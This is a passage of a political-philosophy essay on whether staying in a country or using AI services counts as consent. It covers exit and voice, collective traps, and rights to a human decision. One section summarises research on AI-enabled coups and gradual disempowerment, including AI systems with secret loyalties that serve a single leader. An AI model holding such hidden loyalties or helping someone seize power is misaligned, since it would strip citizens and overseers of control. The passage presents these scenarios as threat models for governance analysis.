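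Some of the demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, while others shouted "we're staying here". Activists in Leipzig told Hirschman in 1992 that the second slogan meant they were staying although they didn't like it, and that the government would not get rid of them. They were staying in protest, which makes them a clear case of people who lived in a country without accepting its government.

Clark, Golder and Golder think that the open border turned quiet East Germans into protesters by giving them a credible threat of exit, and that the government showed how much it had depended on them by giving in. Pfaff, in *Exit Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues instead that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point, a visible event that showed how many others were unhappy. On his account, emigration strengthens protest only up to a certain level, beyond which further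 departures weaken it, presumably because too many of the people who would have marched have gone.

These explanations are compatible, and one revolution is not enough evidence to tell them apart. Among other changes in 1989, the Soviet Union no longer seemed willing to send troops to save its allies, so protest became less dangerous just as leaving became easier. Comparing many places with different levels of emigration would provide better evidence.

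### Emigration and labour politics in Sweden

Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, made such a comparison for nineteenth-century Sweden. The data cover 1.1 million emigrants, according to Benevit's (2024) summary. Simply comparing places with high and low emigration would be misleading, because poverty or a bad landlord might have driven people both to emigrate and to join a union.

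Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for a cause of emigration that had no other connection with later politics. Severe frosts in the 1860s started a first wave of emigration, and people could leave more easily after a bad harvest if they lived near a port. Frost and distance to a port might each affect politics in other ways, so Karadja and Prawitz used the two in combination. They tested whether frost increased emigration, and later political activity, more in places where travel was cheap than in places where it was expensive.

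They found that emigration substantially increased membership of the labour movement, participation in strikes and voting in the places the emigrants had left. Welfare spending rose too. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that this happened because workers with contacts in the United States could get jobs there. That strengthened their position against their employers at home, so more of them took the risk of organising. In the game, such contacts raised E, and workers could use the threat of leaving even if they never emigrated.

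The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom challenged this result in a comment whose abstract appears in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022). He found that the result did not hold up when he chose appropriate control variables, calculated uncertainty with a method valid for observations that come in related groups, or measured emigration in what he considered a better way. The Swedish case therefore offers a plausible account of how exit can strengthen voice, but the statistical support for it remains in dispute.

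### When rulers are glad to see people go

Emigration can also help an autocrat by removing opponents. Hirschman noted in 1970 that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he joked that the region's generous right of asylum was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans leave by boat from the port of Mariel. His government survived for decades afterwards, though this does not show that the boatlift saved it.

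The effect of emigration on a ruler depends on who leaves. East Germany was losing doctors and skilled workers it could not replace, whereas a general who expels three newspaper editors loses only his critics. The game assumes that every citizen's loyalty has some positive value, L, to the government. For the editors, L may be negative, in which case the government would be glad to see them go and their threat to leave would not restrain it.

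### What AI does to complaint and exit

AI could change every quantity in the game, most obviously c, the cost of complaining. By the end, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers, but they still could not listen to everybody. Software can read every message in a country and pick out the people who are starting to organise. If punishment becomes more likely and c rises from 0.2 to 0.8, winning is worth only 0.2 to the citizen in the table's first row, so she would rather leave for 0.3, even though the government would have given in if she had complained. A citizen with no exit was already silent in the simple game, but monitoring also makes it harder for her to start the sort of strike that could win even when nobody can leave.

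AI can lower c as well. Marta, who dislikes the system that scores her housing application, could use a chatbot to write her appeal and find other applicants with the same complaint. Whether this helps her more than monitoring hurts her depends a good deal on who runs the chatbot and who can read what she types into it.

People who could never leave can get concessions only while the government thinks they might. By monitoring people's savings, language lessons and rejected visa applications, a government could estimate quite accurately who was bluffing about leaving. It could then make concessions to an engineer with a job offer in Canada and ignore her neighbour who could not leave, even though both had signed the same petition.

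Exit is worth less when people would face the same conditions elsewhere. Suppose moving abroad would make Marta 0.4 worse off, but a country where officials decide housing cases would restore 0.7 of what she has lost. Exit is then worth 0.3 to her, so her threat to leave is credible. If that country adopts the same scoring system, moving might restore only 0.1. Exit would then be worth −0.3, and she would have no credible threat, even though the border is as open as before and the burden of moving is still 0.4.

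AI could make some moves easier. Translation software would help Hume's peasant, who knew no foreign language. If it lowered Marta's cost of moving from 0.4 to 0.2, exit would be worth more to her as long as she still had somewhere better to go, though the software cannot get her a visa. Under a single global regime there would be nowhere better to go, so the only exit left in the game's sense would be to stop cooperating.

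### When rulers no longer need their subjects

The value of non-cooperation depends on L, and AI might change L more than anything else. Rulers have always needed many people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and fight. If machines did most of this work, a ruler would lose little when people refused to do it. A fall in L from 2 to 0.5 moves the citizen from the first row of the table to the second, where complaining is useless and she leaves. The change is worse for her in the extended game, because a government that would once have left her alone now takes the benefit.

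In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that people could lose influence over all of them as AI takes over the work. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and a state that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, even if together they leave ordinary people with little to offer that anyone needs.

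A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, describes a faster route. Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that did their work could remove that obstacle, particularly if the systems obeyed one leader, had secret loyalties, or were far more capable than any available to the leader's opponents.

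On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, many of them expecting the security forces to shoot. Nobody gave or carried out an order to fire, which made the much larger marches of the following weeks possible. Officers had to consider whether their men would obey and what would happen to all of them afterwards. Whether armed drones carried out such an order would depend on how people had built and instructed them.

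Oil states offer a partial precedent. Rulers who live on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and many political scientists think this makes them less responsive, an effect called the political resource curse. Researchers dispute how strong the effect is, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry, which suggests that it matters what protections people already have when their ruler no longer needs their taxes. But oil states still need soldiers and clerks, while a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might not.

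More optimistically, a ruler who doesn't need people may not need to take anything from them either. The game assumes that the disputed benefit is worth the same to both sides. If AI made food, housing and medicine very cheap, a benefit worth 1 to Marta might cost her government almost nothing, and a mildly benevolent government would let her have it. Most people could then live comfortably, but this would not protect them if the ruler changed his mind, or give them things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as land or a share in power.

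Another reply is that voters in a democracy do not get their power from being useful. Few governments need pensioners' labour, yet pensioners do well because they vote. This holds as long as the government has to hold elections and leave office when it loses. But a prime minister cannot safely ignore an election result mainly because judges, civil servants and soldiers would stop obeying her. If AI systems did those people's jobs, the vote would be only as secure as the systems' obedience to the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to make AI systems follow the law instead of any one person, check them for hidden loyalties, and prevent a single small group from having sole access to the most capable ones.

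Rulers who stop depending on most people may also come to depend more on a few. AI needs chips, electricity and engineers, and whoever supplies them could make demands. As in Mexico before 1929, this might make a government very attentive to one part of the country without helping the rest. Every government also still needs its population. States raise much of their revenue from people's wages and spending, and they employ human officials, police and soldiers. L would have to fall a long way for most citizens before the game's second row described them.

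If a ruler no longer needed people's labour, leaving might become easier. East Germany built its wall to stop losing workers it needed. A ruler whose machines did the work would not have that reason to keep people in, and might even pay their fares. If other countries would take them in, those who stayed would have had a real chance to refuse, so their staying would be better evidence of consent than it was in East Germany. But they would have less power over the ruler than the East Germans had, because he would not mind if they left.

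## Whether using AI services counts as consent

Most people could give up an AI service more easily than they could leave their country, since closing a chatbot account takes a few minutes and emigrating can mean losing a home and a job. Using the service may therefore seem a better sign of consent than living in the country. Locke thought a week's lodging was enough to show consent to a country's laws, and someone who renews a subscription every month has made a more deliberate choice than a lodger.

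Giving up an AI service doesn't always free a person from it. Most of a country's laws stop applying to someone who moves abroad, but after a woman cancels her chatbot subscription, her bank may still use the same model to assess her loan application, and her colleagues may still paste her emails into it. AI systems can also affect people who have never used them.

### From signing up to having no say

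Use is the best evidence of consent when a person chooses a service for herself. The terms of consumer AI services commonly include a clause that counts use as acceptance, as ChatGPT's have for years. Such a clause works like the sign at the port terminal in Barbados. Someone who sees it and keeps using the service, though she could get similar help elsewhere, has agreed to something. Few people read such terms, but a contract can bind a person who signs it without reading it, at least to its ordinary provisions.

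Using a product is a weaker sign of consent to AI when the company adds the AI after people already have the product. Suppose software begins to summarise the messages in an email account that a man has had for fifteen years. He keeps using the account because everyone he knows writes to him there, which shows that he still wants email. If the company told him about the change and gave him an obvious way to switch it off, leaving it on would be a slightly stronger sign of consent. But many people never change default settings, and Simmons's conditions require a person to know that his inaction counts as an answer.

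Some employers now require their staff to use AI. Suppose an insurance company tells its claims handlers to draft every letter with an AI assistant, which also records how long each letter takes. One handler clicks "accept" because she would lose her job otherwise. She agreed to let the company choose her tools when she joined, so it may be entitled to make her use the assistant. But any such entitlement comes from her employment contract, and her click adds nothing to it. If the contract doesn't cover the recording, the click is poor evidence that she accepts it. The customers who receive the letters haven't been asked to accept anything.

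Marta is in the same position as those customers. The ministry uses a system to score her housing application, but she has never used it herself. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* describes several ways people become subject to automated decisions involuntarily. A single body may control what they need, as when a court runs a risk assessment on a defendant. In other cases, every provider in a sector uses such systems, or people can't realistically use the one that doesn't.

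The same paper suggests that informed consent may require people to know what data a model learned from, how an institution has fitted it into its other systems, and how all this affects their own chances. That may be too demanding, since patients validly consent to general anaesthetics that doctors don't fully understand. Marta could probably consent to the scoring system if she knew what it decided, how it might harm her and how to challenge it. But better information would not give her anywhere else to apply, and the paper treats the lack of alternatives as the more serious problem. It concludes that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems that people can reasonably do without, which would include a playlist generator but not a parole score.

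Automation can also give power to people whom nobody has authorised. The paper's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial. Anyone who builds such a program has to decide how many harmless people it may flag to catch one more dangerous person. Reasonable people disagree about that decision, and a defendant who accepted the court's authority had not thereby agreed to let Northpointe make it.

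In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare present AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and conclude that it falls short of all five. Hobbes counted continued obedience as acceptance of a ruler. Chung and Schiff reply that such acceptance can't be distinguished from submission when refusal means destitution, as it may for someone whose welfare payments depend on an automated decision. Locke's theory requires a right of exit, and they think this right is worth nothing to people who cannot take part in society without automated tax filing or digital identity checks. Nozick's theory, as they read it, relies on people not resisting the associations that protect them, but people who cannot leave an association may not resist it even if they don't accept it.

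Their paper compares theories and does not measure how many people depend on these services. The point about exit is convincing for a welfare claimant but less so for someone who can still post a paper tax return. They are also too quick to class Rousseau as rejecting tacit consent. He wanted citizens to make their own laws, but he held that once a free state exists, living there counts as consent. A follower of Rousseau could therefore accept a scoring system that a free people had adopted by majority vote for the common good, even if Marta had voted against it, but not one whose rules a contractor had made up.

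### Accepting terms and accepting a ruler

A user who freely accepts a chatbot's terms agrees to things like payment, permitted uses and what the company may do with her data. This doesn't mean she has accepted the company as a ruler, any more than joining a gym gives its owner authority over a member's life. Whether her agreement counts as consent to the company's power depends on how far that power extends beyond what she agreed to.

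*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines governing as settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A platform that blocks videos it thinks infringe copyright is governing, because it applies a rule to disputes between other people, whereas a company that shows someone an advertisement for shoes is only influencing her.

Lazar thinks that chatbots govern their users too. Developers train a model to follow written principles, but these are often ambiguous and sometimes conflict, so the model does much of the interpreting. A user may accept a rule against helping people to make bombs without knowing which chemistry questions the model will refuse to answer. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* complained that it was hard to see how the refusals of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, related to the company's vague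 terms of service. Developers have since published more about how they want their models to behave. Some uncertainty is acceptable, since football players accept a referee without knowing how he will judge every tackle, but they can see his decisions and a league can replace him.

Whether use counts as consent also depends on what is at stake. Lazar grants that a state has far more power over any one person than a platform does, since losing a Google account is much less serious than being sent to war. In other respects platforms may have more power. They shape friendships, romances and family life, which liberal states mostly leave alone, and a single chief executive may control decisions that affect billions of people. A user who accepted the risk of losing an account did not thereby accept everything else the company might come to control.

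The fifth link in the argument from staying requires that consent cover the power a ruler now exercises. This condition can fail gradually. Someone might sign up for an assistant that drafts letters, and a few years later find that she needs it to book a doctor or deal with the tax office. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* mentions a British trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about government services, and raises the concern that such a service gives a private company control over how the public deals with its government. A person who accepted OpenAI's terms to write a birthday poem has not consented to that control.

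Following a service's rules also doesn't show that a user accepts them. Lazar imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made disobedience impossible. Nobody there steals or hits anyone, because the software doesn't carry out the attempt. Its residents would comply perfectly even if they hated every rule. People can break ordinary laws, so obeying one when they could get away with breaking it may show some acceptance. Real software doesn't block every violation as Pre-Emptopolis does, but when a service does make an action impossible, a user's failure to do it doesn't show what she thinks of the restriction.

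### What people get from AI, and what that reveals

Many people nonetheless choose to use AI, often for good reasons. A teenager whose parents can't afford a tutor can get algebra explained at midnight, and an immigrant who struggles with English can write a firm letter to his landlord. According to the economic principle of revealed preference, people's choices show what they want, often more reliably than their opinions do. A woman who complains about an AI company but renews her subscription evidently thinks the service is worth the money.

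Lazar accepts much of this. He thinks people gain too much from algorithmic services to give them up, and he says that choosing to connect with others in this way is utterly different from contracting into slavery. Dismissing all these choices as ignorant or forced would mean treating adults like children.

But a person's choice shows only which of her available options she prefers, and other people's choices may already have removed the option she would like best. This leads to one of Lazar's three objections to the idea that people authorise a service by staying with it.

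Suppose Ravi's friends have all uploaded their photographs and address books to a platform. The platform can now work out where he lives, whom he knows and roughly how much he earns, whether or not he joins. Joining would at least let him see the photographs. If he joins, he shows that he would rather see them, given that he will be profiled anyway. He doesn't show that he accepts the profiling, because refusing to join would not have prevented it. Lazar concludes that consent cannot be morally effective when a person reasonably believes that enough others will agree whatever he does.

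This goes slightly too far. If a developer has bought every other house on a street to demolish them, the last owner may sell because holding out would not save the street. His sale still transfers his house, but it doesn't show that he was content to see the street demolished. Similarly, Ravi may have let the platform use the photographs he uploads himself, but we can't infer that he agreed to anything that his refusal would not have changed.

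When Ravi's friends let the platform read their conversations with him, they had the right to share the messages they had written but not his replies. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that people who consent to something lack the authority to commit others to bearing the burdens of that consent.

Lazar also thinks individual consent is the wrong basis for power over goods that people can only have together, such as a healthy public debate. A million users accepting a service does not amount to a collective decision to have it, because each user decided only whether to join, given that everyone else had. Nobody asked them whether the service should exist at all, and a person can sensibly join it while thinking it should not.

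### Two experiments on using what others use

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do answer this way. They ran experiments on the value of TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students, and gave the students incentives to answer truthfully.

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by how much she would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, the students benefited from both platforms. But a student who leaves TikTok while her friends stay may be worse off than if TikTok had never existed, because she misses their jokes and plans. When the researchers counted this harm to non-users, they estimated that the platforms made the students worse off overall. Such a product is a collective trap, meaning that people use it because others do but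 would prefer that nobody used it.

Both results can be true of one person, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a world where nobody has the app is worth 0 to Nadia. If all her friends use it and she doesn't, she feels left out, which is worth −50. If she uses it too, she wastes a lot of time but keeps up with them, which is worth −10. She would need to be paid 40 to leave on her own, so the usual measure counts the app as a benefit of 40. But she would pay up to 10 to make it disappear for everyone. An observer who saw only that she opened it every day might think she was glad it existed.

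The students were young, and both platforms depend on having one's friends there, but a chatbot that explains a tax form is just as useful if nobody else has one. The students also had to imagine a world without apps that everyone around them used. So the experiment shows that people can use a product heavily and still wish it would go away, but not that users of AI feel this way.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied AI more directly in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, recruiting 1,992 parents of teenagers for two main experiments. The paper was later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*.

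In the first experiment, 993 American parents each stated the most money they would give up to get their child a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. They gave a figure for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then picked one parent in a hundred and drew a sum of money at random. If the parent's figure was higher than the sum, the parent got the subscription instead of the money. This gave parents a reason to be honest, since anyone who exaggerated might get the subscription when they would have preferred the money.

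Parents would pay about $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers who used AI. As that share rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the amount they would pay rose by more than 60 per cent.

The researchers told all these parents that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. They also told about half of them, chosen at random, that school students in a field experiment who had learned with a chatbot later scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. This warning made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on students' skills. Among those who read it, 57 per cent said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others, but both groups were willing to pay almost the same amount for the subscription.

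AI's popularity seems to have made parents want it more because they feared their children would fall behind, rather than because it convinced them that AI was good. Their demand would have been a fair sign of approval if popularity had convinced them of AI's merits, but follow-up experiments count against that explanation. Parents asked to imagine that 80 per cent of teenagers used AI supported a ban no less than those asked to imagine 20 per cent. In another experiment, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change how good they thought it was. When the researchers asked parents who let their teenagers use AI why they still wanted a ban, about a fifth mentioned the fear of their children falling behind or something like it, which was the most common kind of reason.

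The warning turned more parents against AI in schools but did not reduce what they would pay for it, so a company that looked only at its sales would not have noticed the change in opinion.

This study has limits too. The parents came from an online survey platform, and only the 49.9 per cent of respondents who passed a question checking that they understood the payment procedure could continue. No money depended on what parents said about a ban, so they could support one more freely than they could spend. They were also choosing for their children, and someone who would happily fall behind her own colleagues may not risk the same for her son. In the second experiment, which did not mention AI's short-run benefits, the warning had a somewhat larger but still muted effect on demand. Even after reading the warning, 43 per cent of parents in the first experiment did not say they wanted AI kept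 away from all students, and many of them may have thought AI was worth having.

### Whether switching providers is enough

People who can't avoid AI may still be able to choose which company's AI they use. Large numbers of users moved from one chatbot to another in 2026, so these companies' customers can leave. A chatbot is easier to leave than a social network because a user's friends don't have to move with her, though she may lose saved conversations or have to rebuild the tools she uses at work. If a company adopts a policy that makes the news, its rivals offer much the same help, and a user who knows all this stays, that is fairly good evidence that she can tolerate the policy. It is better evidence than residence usually gives.

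A user's choice of company is evidence of consent only on matters where the companies differ. If they all reserve the right to change their terms at any time, a user cannot reject that practice by switching, just as Marta could not escape the scoring system by moving to another country that used it. Also, only the account holder can switch. Dolores can't replace the assistant that her employer bought, and neither can the people who receive her letters.

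Lazar's second objection is that staying with one provider gives it authority only if another provider is a reasonable alternative, and that a reasonable alternative must itself govern by fair procedures, for justified ends and with proper authority. Anyone who argues that the freedom to leave gives a provider authority therefore has to explain where the other provider's authority comes from. It cannot come only from its users' freedom to move back to the first provider, because then each company's authority would depend on the other's.

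A defender could avoid this circle by arguing that a provider might be a reasonable alternative if it treated its users decently, even if it had no authority to govern them. Similarly, a tenant with a bullying landlord has a real choice if the landlord next door is honest and keeps the roof in repair, even though nobody elected him. This argument seems right for ordinary services, but it is less convincing when the provider also decides who may speak in public.

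Lazar also points out that a bad provider could take advantage of a good one. Suppose one platform spends ten pounds a year per user on moderators and appeals, while its rival spends nothing. If a platform gets its authority from users' freedom to leave, the rival has authority over its users because they could have had better treatment that the responsible platform pays for. The rival might then use its savings to drive the responsible platform out of business. Its users would then have nowhere better to go, and by the same argument it would lose its authority.

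A defender might compare these users to people who choose a cheap airline, knowing they could pay more for a comfortable seat. This comparison is a good reply when users know what they are giving up and bear the loss themselves. But poor moderation also harms people who never joined, such as a teacher whose pupils spread lies about her on a platform she has never used.

Easy switching lets users escape bad rule, but it can also make good governance harder. Lazar notes that effective governance needs some central authority, and that exit weakens this authority. Someone banned from one platform for harassment can continue harassing people on another with laxer rules.

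### Take it or leave it

Lazar would object to a company that governs users on take-it-or-leave-it terms even if they knew the terms, had good alternatives and harmed nobody else by agreeing. He thinks that people who defend power on the grounds that users can leave treat interference with individual liberty as the only thing wrong with it. He also cares about whether people relate to one another as equals and can shape the terms of their shared life. A right to leave protects users' liberty, but the company still makes all the decisions while they stay.

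His other objections raise doubts about whether use shows consent, but this one would apply even if every user had explicitly and willingly agreed. A novice who enters a monastery may sincerely consent to obey the abbot, but the two are still not equals there. So the objection shows at most that consent isn't enough to make a ruler legitimate. Someone who believes that free adults may accept unequal terms will not find it decisive.

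Lazar's objection also applies to some services much more than others. A supermarket sets its prices without consulting its customers, but few people feel that this makes them its subjects, and the supermarket doesn't decide how they may deal with one another. A platform does decide this when it ranks sellers or settles which side of a political argument more people will see, so the objection is strong there. It is weak against a company that sells a grammar checker.

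A company might answer that it obeys the law, so an elected government has in effect authorised what it does. Lazar replies that many of its users live in other countries and had no part in choosing that government. He thinks that even those who did vote should not have to accept indirect authorisation when a company's power pervades their lives. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues similarly that we have reason to object to employers' power over their staff even though employment law permits it. If Anderson is right, Dolores could have a complaint about the assistant even though her contract allows it and the law allows her contract.

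Lazar would rather base authority on people's opportunities to resist. If people can challenge a ruler formally and informally without suffering serious consequences, and they choose not to, he thinks this implies some endorsement.

### Whether accepting the benefits creates a duty

Even if using AI doesn't show consent, it might create a duty of fair play. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed the theory that this duty arises from other people's restraint. If villagers take turns watering their gardens during a drought, they can fairly complain about a neighbour who uses the water they saved to run his sprinkler all night. Likewise, people who enjoy what AI provides might have to accept some of its rules.

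In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick objects that people often can't decline a benefit. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to broadcast music, news and stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening at your window. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day to run the broadcast when your turn comes, since you might prefer to have had neither the entertainment nor the duty. In his view, nobody may give people benefits they did not ask for and then demand payment.

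AI that arrives by default is much like those loudspeakers. The man whose email account began to summarise his messages may find the summaries handy, but he doesn't owe the company anything for them. Marta may get her housing decision a month sooner because of the scoring system, but she could not have asked for the slower process. Simmons limits the principle of fair play to people who accept a benefit rather than merely receive it, and neither Marta nor the man with the email account has accepted anything in his sense.

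Klosko defends a version of the principle that does not require acceptance. He argues that people may owe a fair share towards goods that nobody can do without, such as national defence, even if they cannot avoid receiving them. Email summaries are not such goods. But the argument might apply to AI systems if they one day ran the hospitals and the water supply. It would apply even under a single global regime, because it does not depend on people being able to leave.

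Even then, people would owe the duty to one another, and only within limits. The villagers can complain about the sprinkler because they went without water themselves. A chatbot company has sold its subscriber a service, not restrained itself for her sake, and once she has paid, it is hard to see what more she owes it. The members of an online forum are more like the villagers. If they all refrain from posting advertisements, a newcomer who enjoys reading the forum should refrain as well. That supports the owner's rule against spam, but not a rule he makes only to increase his income.

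Collective traps are a further problem for fair play, which assumes that a scheme leaves people better off. Nadia is better off with the app than she would be as the only one of her friends without it, but worse off than if none of them had it. Similarly, when the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them have to stand too. They see more than they would by staying seated, but they don't owe the front rows anything for that.

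## What would let staying or using count as consent

Staying in a country or using a service is usually poor evidence of consent because people have no good way to refuse. Staying counts as consent only if it is a recognised sign of agreement, people know what it means, they can refuse, refusing is bearable, and the consent covers the power in question. Philosophers have proposed giving people land of their own, a choice of communities or a lesser kind of citizenship. Legislators have created the right to have a human make a decision and the right to move one's data between companies. Each of these measures would meet some of the conditions but not others.

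### Land for people who refuse

In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Harry Beran proposed that a state set aside a dissenters' territory where people who refuse its authority could live, so that staying would be a choice even for someone whom no other country would admit. Marta, who objects to the AI system that scores her housing application, could then refuse the state's authority without needing a visa or a new language.

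Beran had argued earlier that residents already know what staying means. As Puryear reports the argument, educated adults know that remaining when they come of age makes them full members of the state, that the state is an association, and that members of an association must obey its rules. They ought to conclude that staying obliges them to obey. Simmons doubts that ordinary citizens know the premises. A government that offered land to dissenters and told everybody why would not have to rely on people working out for themselves what staying means.

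Klosko dismisses Beran's proposed territory for dissenters in a footnote. Beran says little about what life there would be like, and Klosko thinks the territory keeps every disadvantage of having to consent or emigrate and adds a stigma. That is a little harsh, since a woman who moved sixty miles could still visit her mother. But she would lose her home and probably her job, and whether the territory is a reasonable alternative depends heavily on the details Beran leaves out. It might be reasonable if it had farms and a hospital, but not if it were a fenced strip of desert. A state that wants nearly everyone to consent has a reason to offer the worse land.

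In setting A, where many states each govern partly through AI, a decent territory would let people refuse their own state's systems. It would help less in setting B, where a few companies supply services that are hard to live without, because the territory's clinic might have to rent the same diagnostic model as every other clinic.

Under the single global regime of setting C, the territory would be the only place on earth outside the ruler's authority, and it might be too small. Suppose it could hold ten million people, but 5 per cent of humanity, about 400 million, wanted to go. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a similar case, in which ten people in a locked room have a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but they are not free to leave together. If the territory filled up, the people still waiting to get in would not have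 consented by staying where they were.

### Secession

Beran also defended a right to secede, which would let a group take its land with it. Klosko points out that this would help few people, because a dissenter would have to live among a concentrated minority, most of whom wanted to secede, and be willing to accept the new government they formed. If people who object to automated decisions make up 5 per cent of every town, they may number millions and still not be a majority anywhere.

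Defenders of secession usually add further conditions. *Secession and Political Capacity* discusses the requirement that a seceding group be able to perform a state's basic functions, such as protecting human rights, and leave the remaining state able to do the same. Beran and the philosopher David Gauthier also wanted stricter constraints of fairness. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, in a review of Allen Buchanan's book on secession, raises the possibility of extending the right to individuals. The conditions above make that hard, because a household can't run a court. AI might let a few hundred people run their own courts and tax office, but that wouldn't help people who were seceding to get away from AI.

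The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on secession distinguishes secession with the existing state's consent from secession without it. In setting C, secession with consent would be possible only while the regime allowed it. Secession without consent would require a group strong enough to leave against the regime's wishes, and if such groups existed, the regime's rule would not be inescapable.

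### Choosing among communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a framework in which people may found any community that others are willing to join. One community might hold all property in common and another might ban alcohol. A minimal state would stop them from attacking one another or holding members by force. If the communities used AI in different ways, Marta could live in one where human officials decided housing cases. Staying in her community would then be fairly good evidence that she accepted how it decided them.

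Nozick recognised that moving can be difficult, that a community might keep its members ignorant of the others, and that children would need to learn what else was available. His framework for letting people choose among communities also needs someone to enforce it, and people cannot escape the enforcer by moving to another community. A global regime could adopt the framework and leave people free to choose among ten thousand towns. They might consent to their towns' rules, but they would have had no choice about the regime itself. If the regime used AI to check that no town was holding anyone prisoner, a person who objected to AI surveillance could not avoid it by moving.

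The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Free to Move* (2020) that people choose more carefully when they vote with their feet than when they vote at the ballot box. An American voter has roughly a one in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, so she has little reason to study the candidates. A family choosing between two cities has good reason to compare them because its choice determines where it will live. Somin wants to give people more such choices through decentralised government, private communities and freer migration.

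This helps meet the requirement that people know what they are accepting, at least for things they can easily compare. A family can look up rents and school results in an evening, but it would struggle to find out how each city scores housing applications, and might not think to ask until a system had rejected its application.

Carson, in *Exit and Voice*, objects to plans that let people leave but give them no say in how the place they live is run. He criticises charter cities, whose investors write the laws, and Curtis Yarvin's "Patchwork" of company-owned mini-states, where residents who dislike their government can only move. Carson favours a mixture of exit and voice. Some things, such as a workplace or a local power grid, need one policy for everybody. If the people involved can't vote on that policy, the owner decides it and everyone else has to submit or leave.

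The objection applies to Nozick's framework too, since it permits communities that a single owner runs. Nozick could reply that a tenant who knowingly moved into such a community did consent, and that may be true on the day she arrives. But if the owner replaces the housing officer with a scoring system two years later, she must accept the change or pay to move again, and the next owner may do the same. A vote would let her oppose the change without moving. This criticism applies less to Somin's proposals, because people who move between American cities can usually vote in the new one.

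### Staying without full citizenship

A state could also let people refuse its authority and stay where they are. Klosko discusses a proposal by the political theorist Michael Walzer to ask people at nineteen or twenty whether they intend to become citizens. Those who said yes would accept conscription. The others would become "resident aliens at home", who could never vote but would have to fight only if the country itself were in danger.

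This is less coercive than telling people to consent or leave, because those who refuse lose only privileges that the state created. Klosko thinks many people would gladly give those up. When he wrote in 1991, about half of eligible Americans did not vote in presidential elections, and many regarded jury service as a chore. If refusing also freed people from taxes, the burden on everyone else would grow, and more of them would refuse. Walzer avoids this by requiring resident aliens to pay taxes and obey the law. But then people who have expressly refused consent still have the most important political obligations, so those obligations can't come from consent.

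The state could make refusing consent less attractive by withholding services such as student loans and public parks. Klosko replies that it would have to exempt services that children depend on, lower the taxes of people who received less, and let them arrange substitutes. In the harshest version, which he calls "Hobbes's choice", people who refused would lose police protection. They might have to wear special clothing so that officers knew whom to ignore, and criminals would soon learn to recognise it too. Klosko rejects this version because the state could not safely let refusers form their own armed groups, and stopping them from defending themselves would be coercive.

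The clothing would now be unnecessary, because software could recognise a refuser's face and send no patrol. A company that ran a city's transport or clinics could exclude her just as precisely. AI therefore makes it practical to withhold benefits that states once had to give to everyone. People could then refuse a regime by giving up its benefits, even in setting C, where they have nowhere to go. But someone who accepts a regime to avoid living without police or doctors has not had a reasonable alternative.

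### A right to a human decision

A gentler scheme would let Marta refuse the scoring system and keep everything else. Suppose her ministry offered a decision by software in two weeks or by an official in three. If she picked the software, we could fairly say she had consented to it. If the official took fourteen months, she might pick the software only to avoid sleeping in her car, and her choice would be weaker evidence of consent.

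European law grants something like this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Continuing to use a service would not be explicit consent. But a parliament could pass a law allowing Marta's ministry to automate housing decisions without her consent.

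People have used Article 22 in court. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 still applied. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by a woman refused a loan, that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on its score. In both cases people challenged decisions that had already gone against them, which is different from having a choice beforehand.

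Governments have also moved to narrow the right. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if people can ask for human intervention afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. Under that wording, a bank could leave loan decisions to software even with plenty of loan officers on staff.

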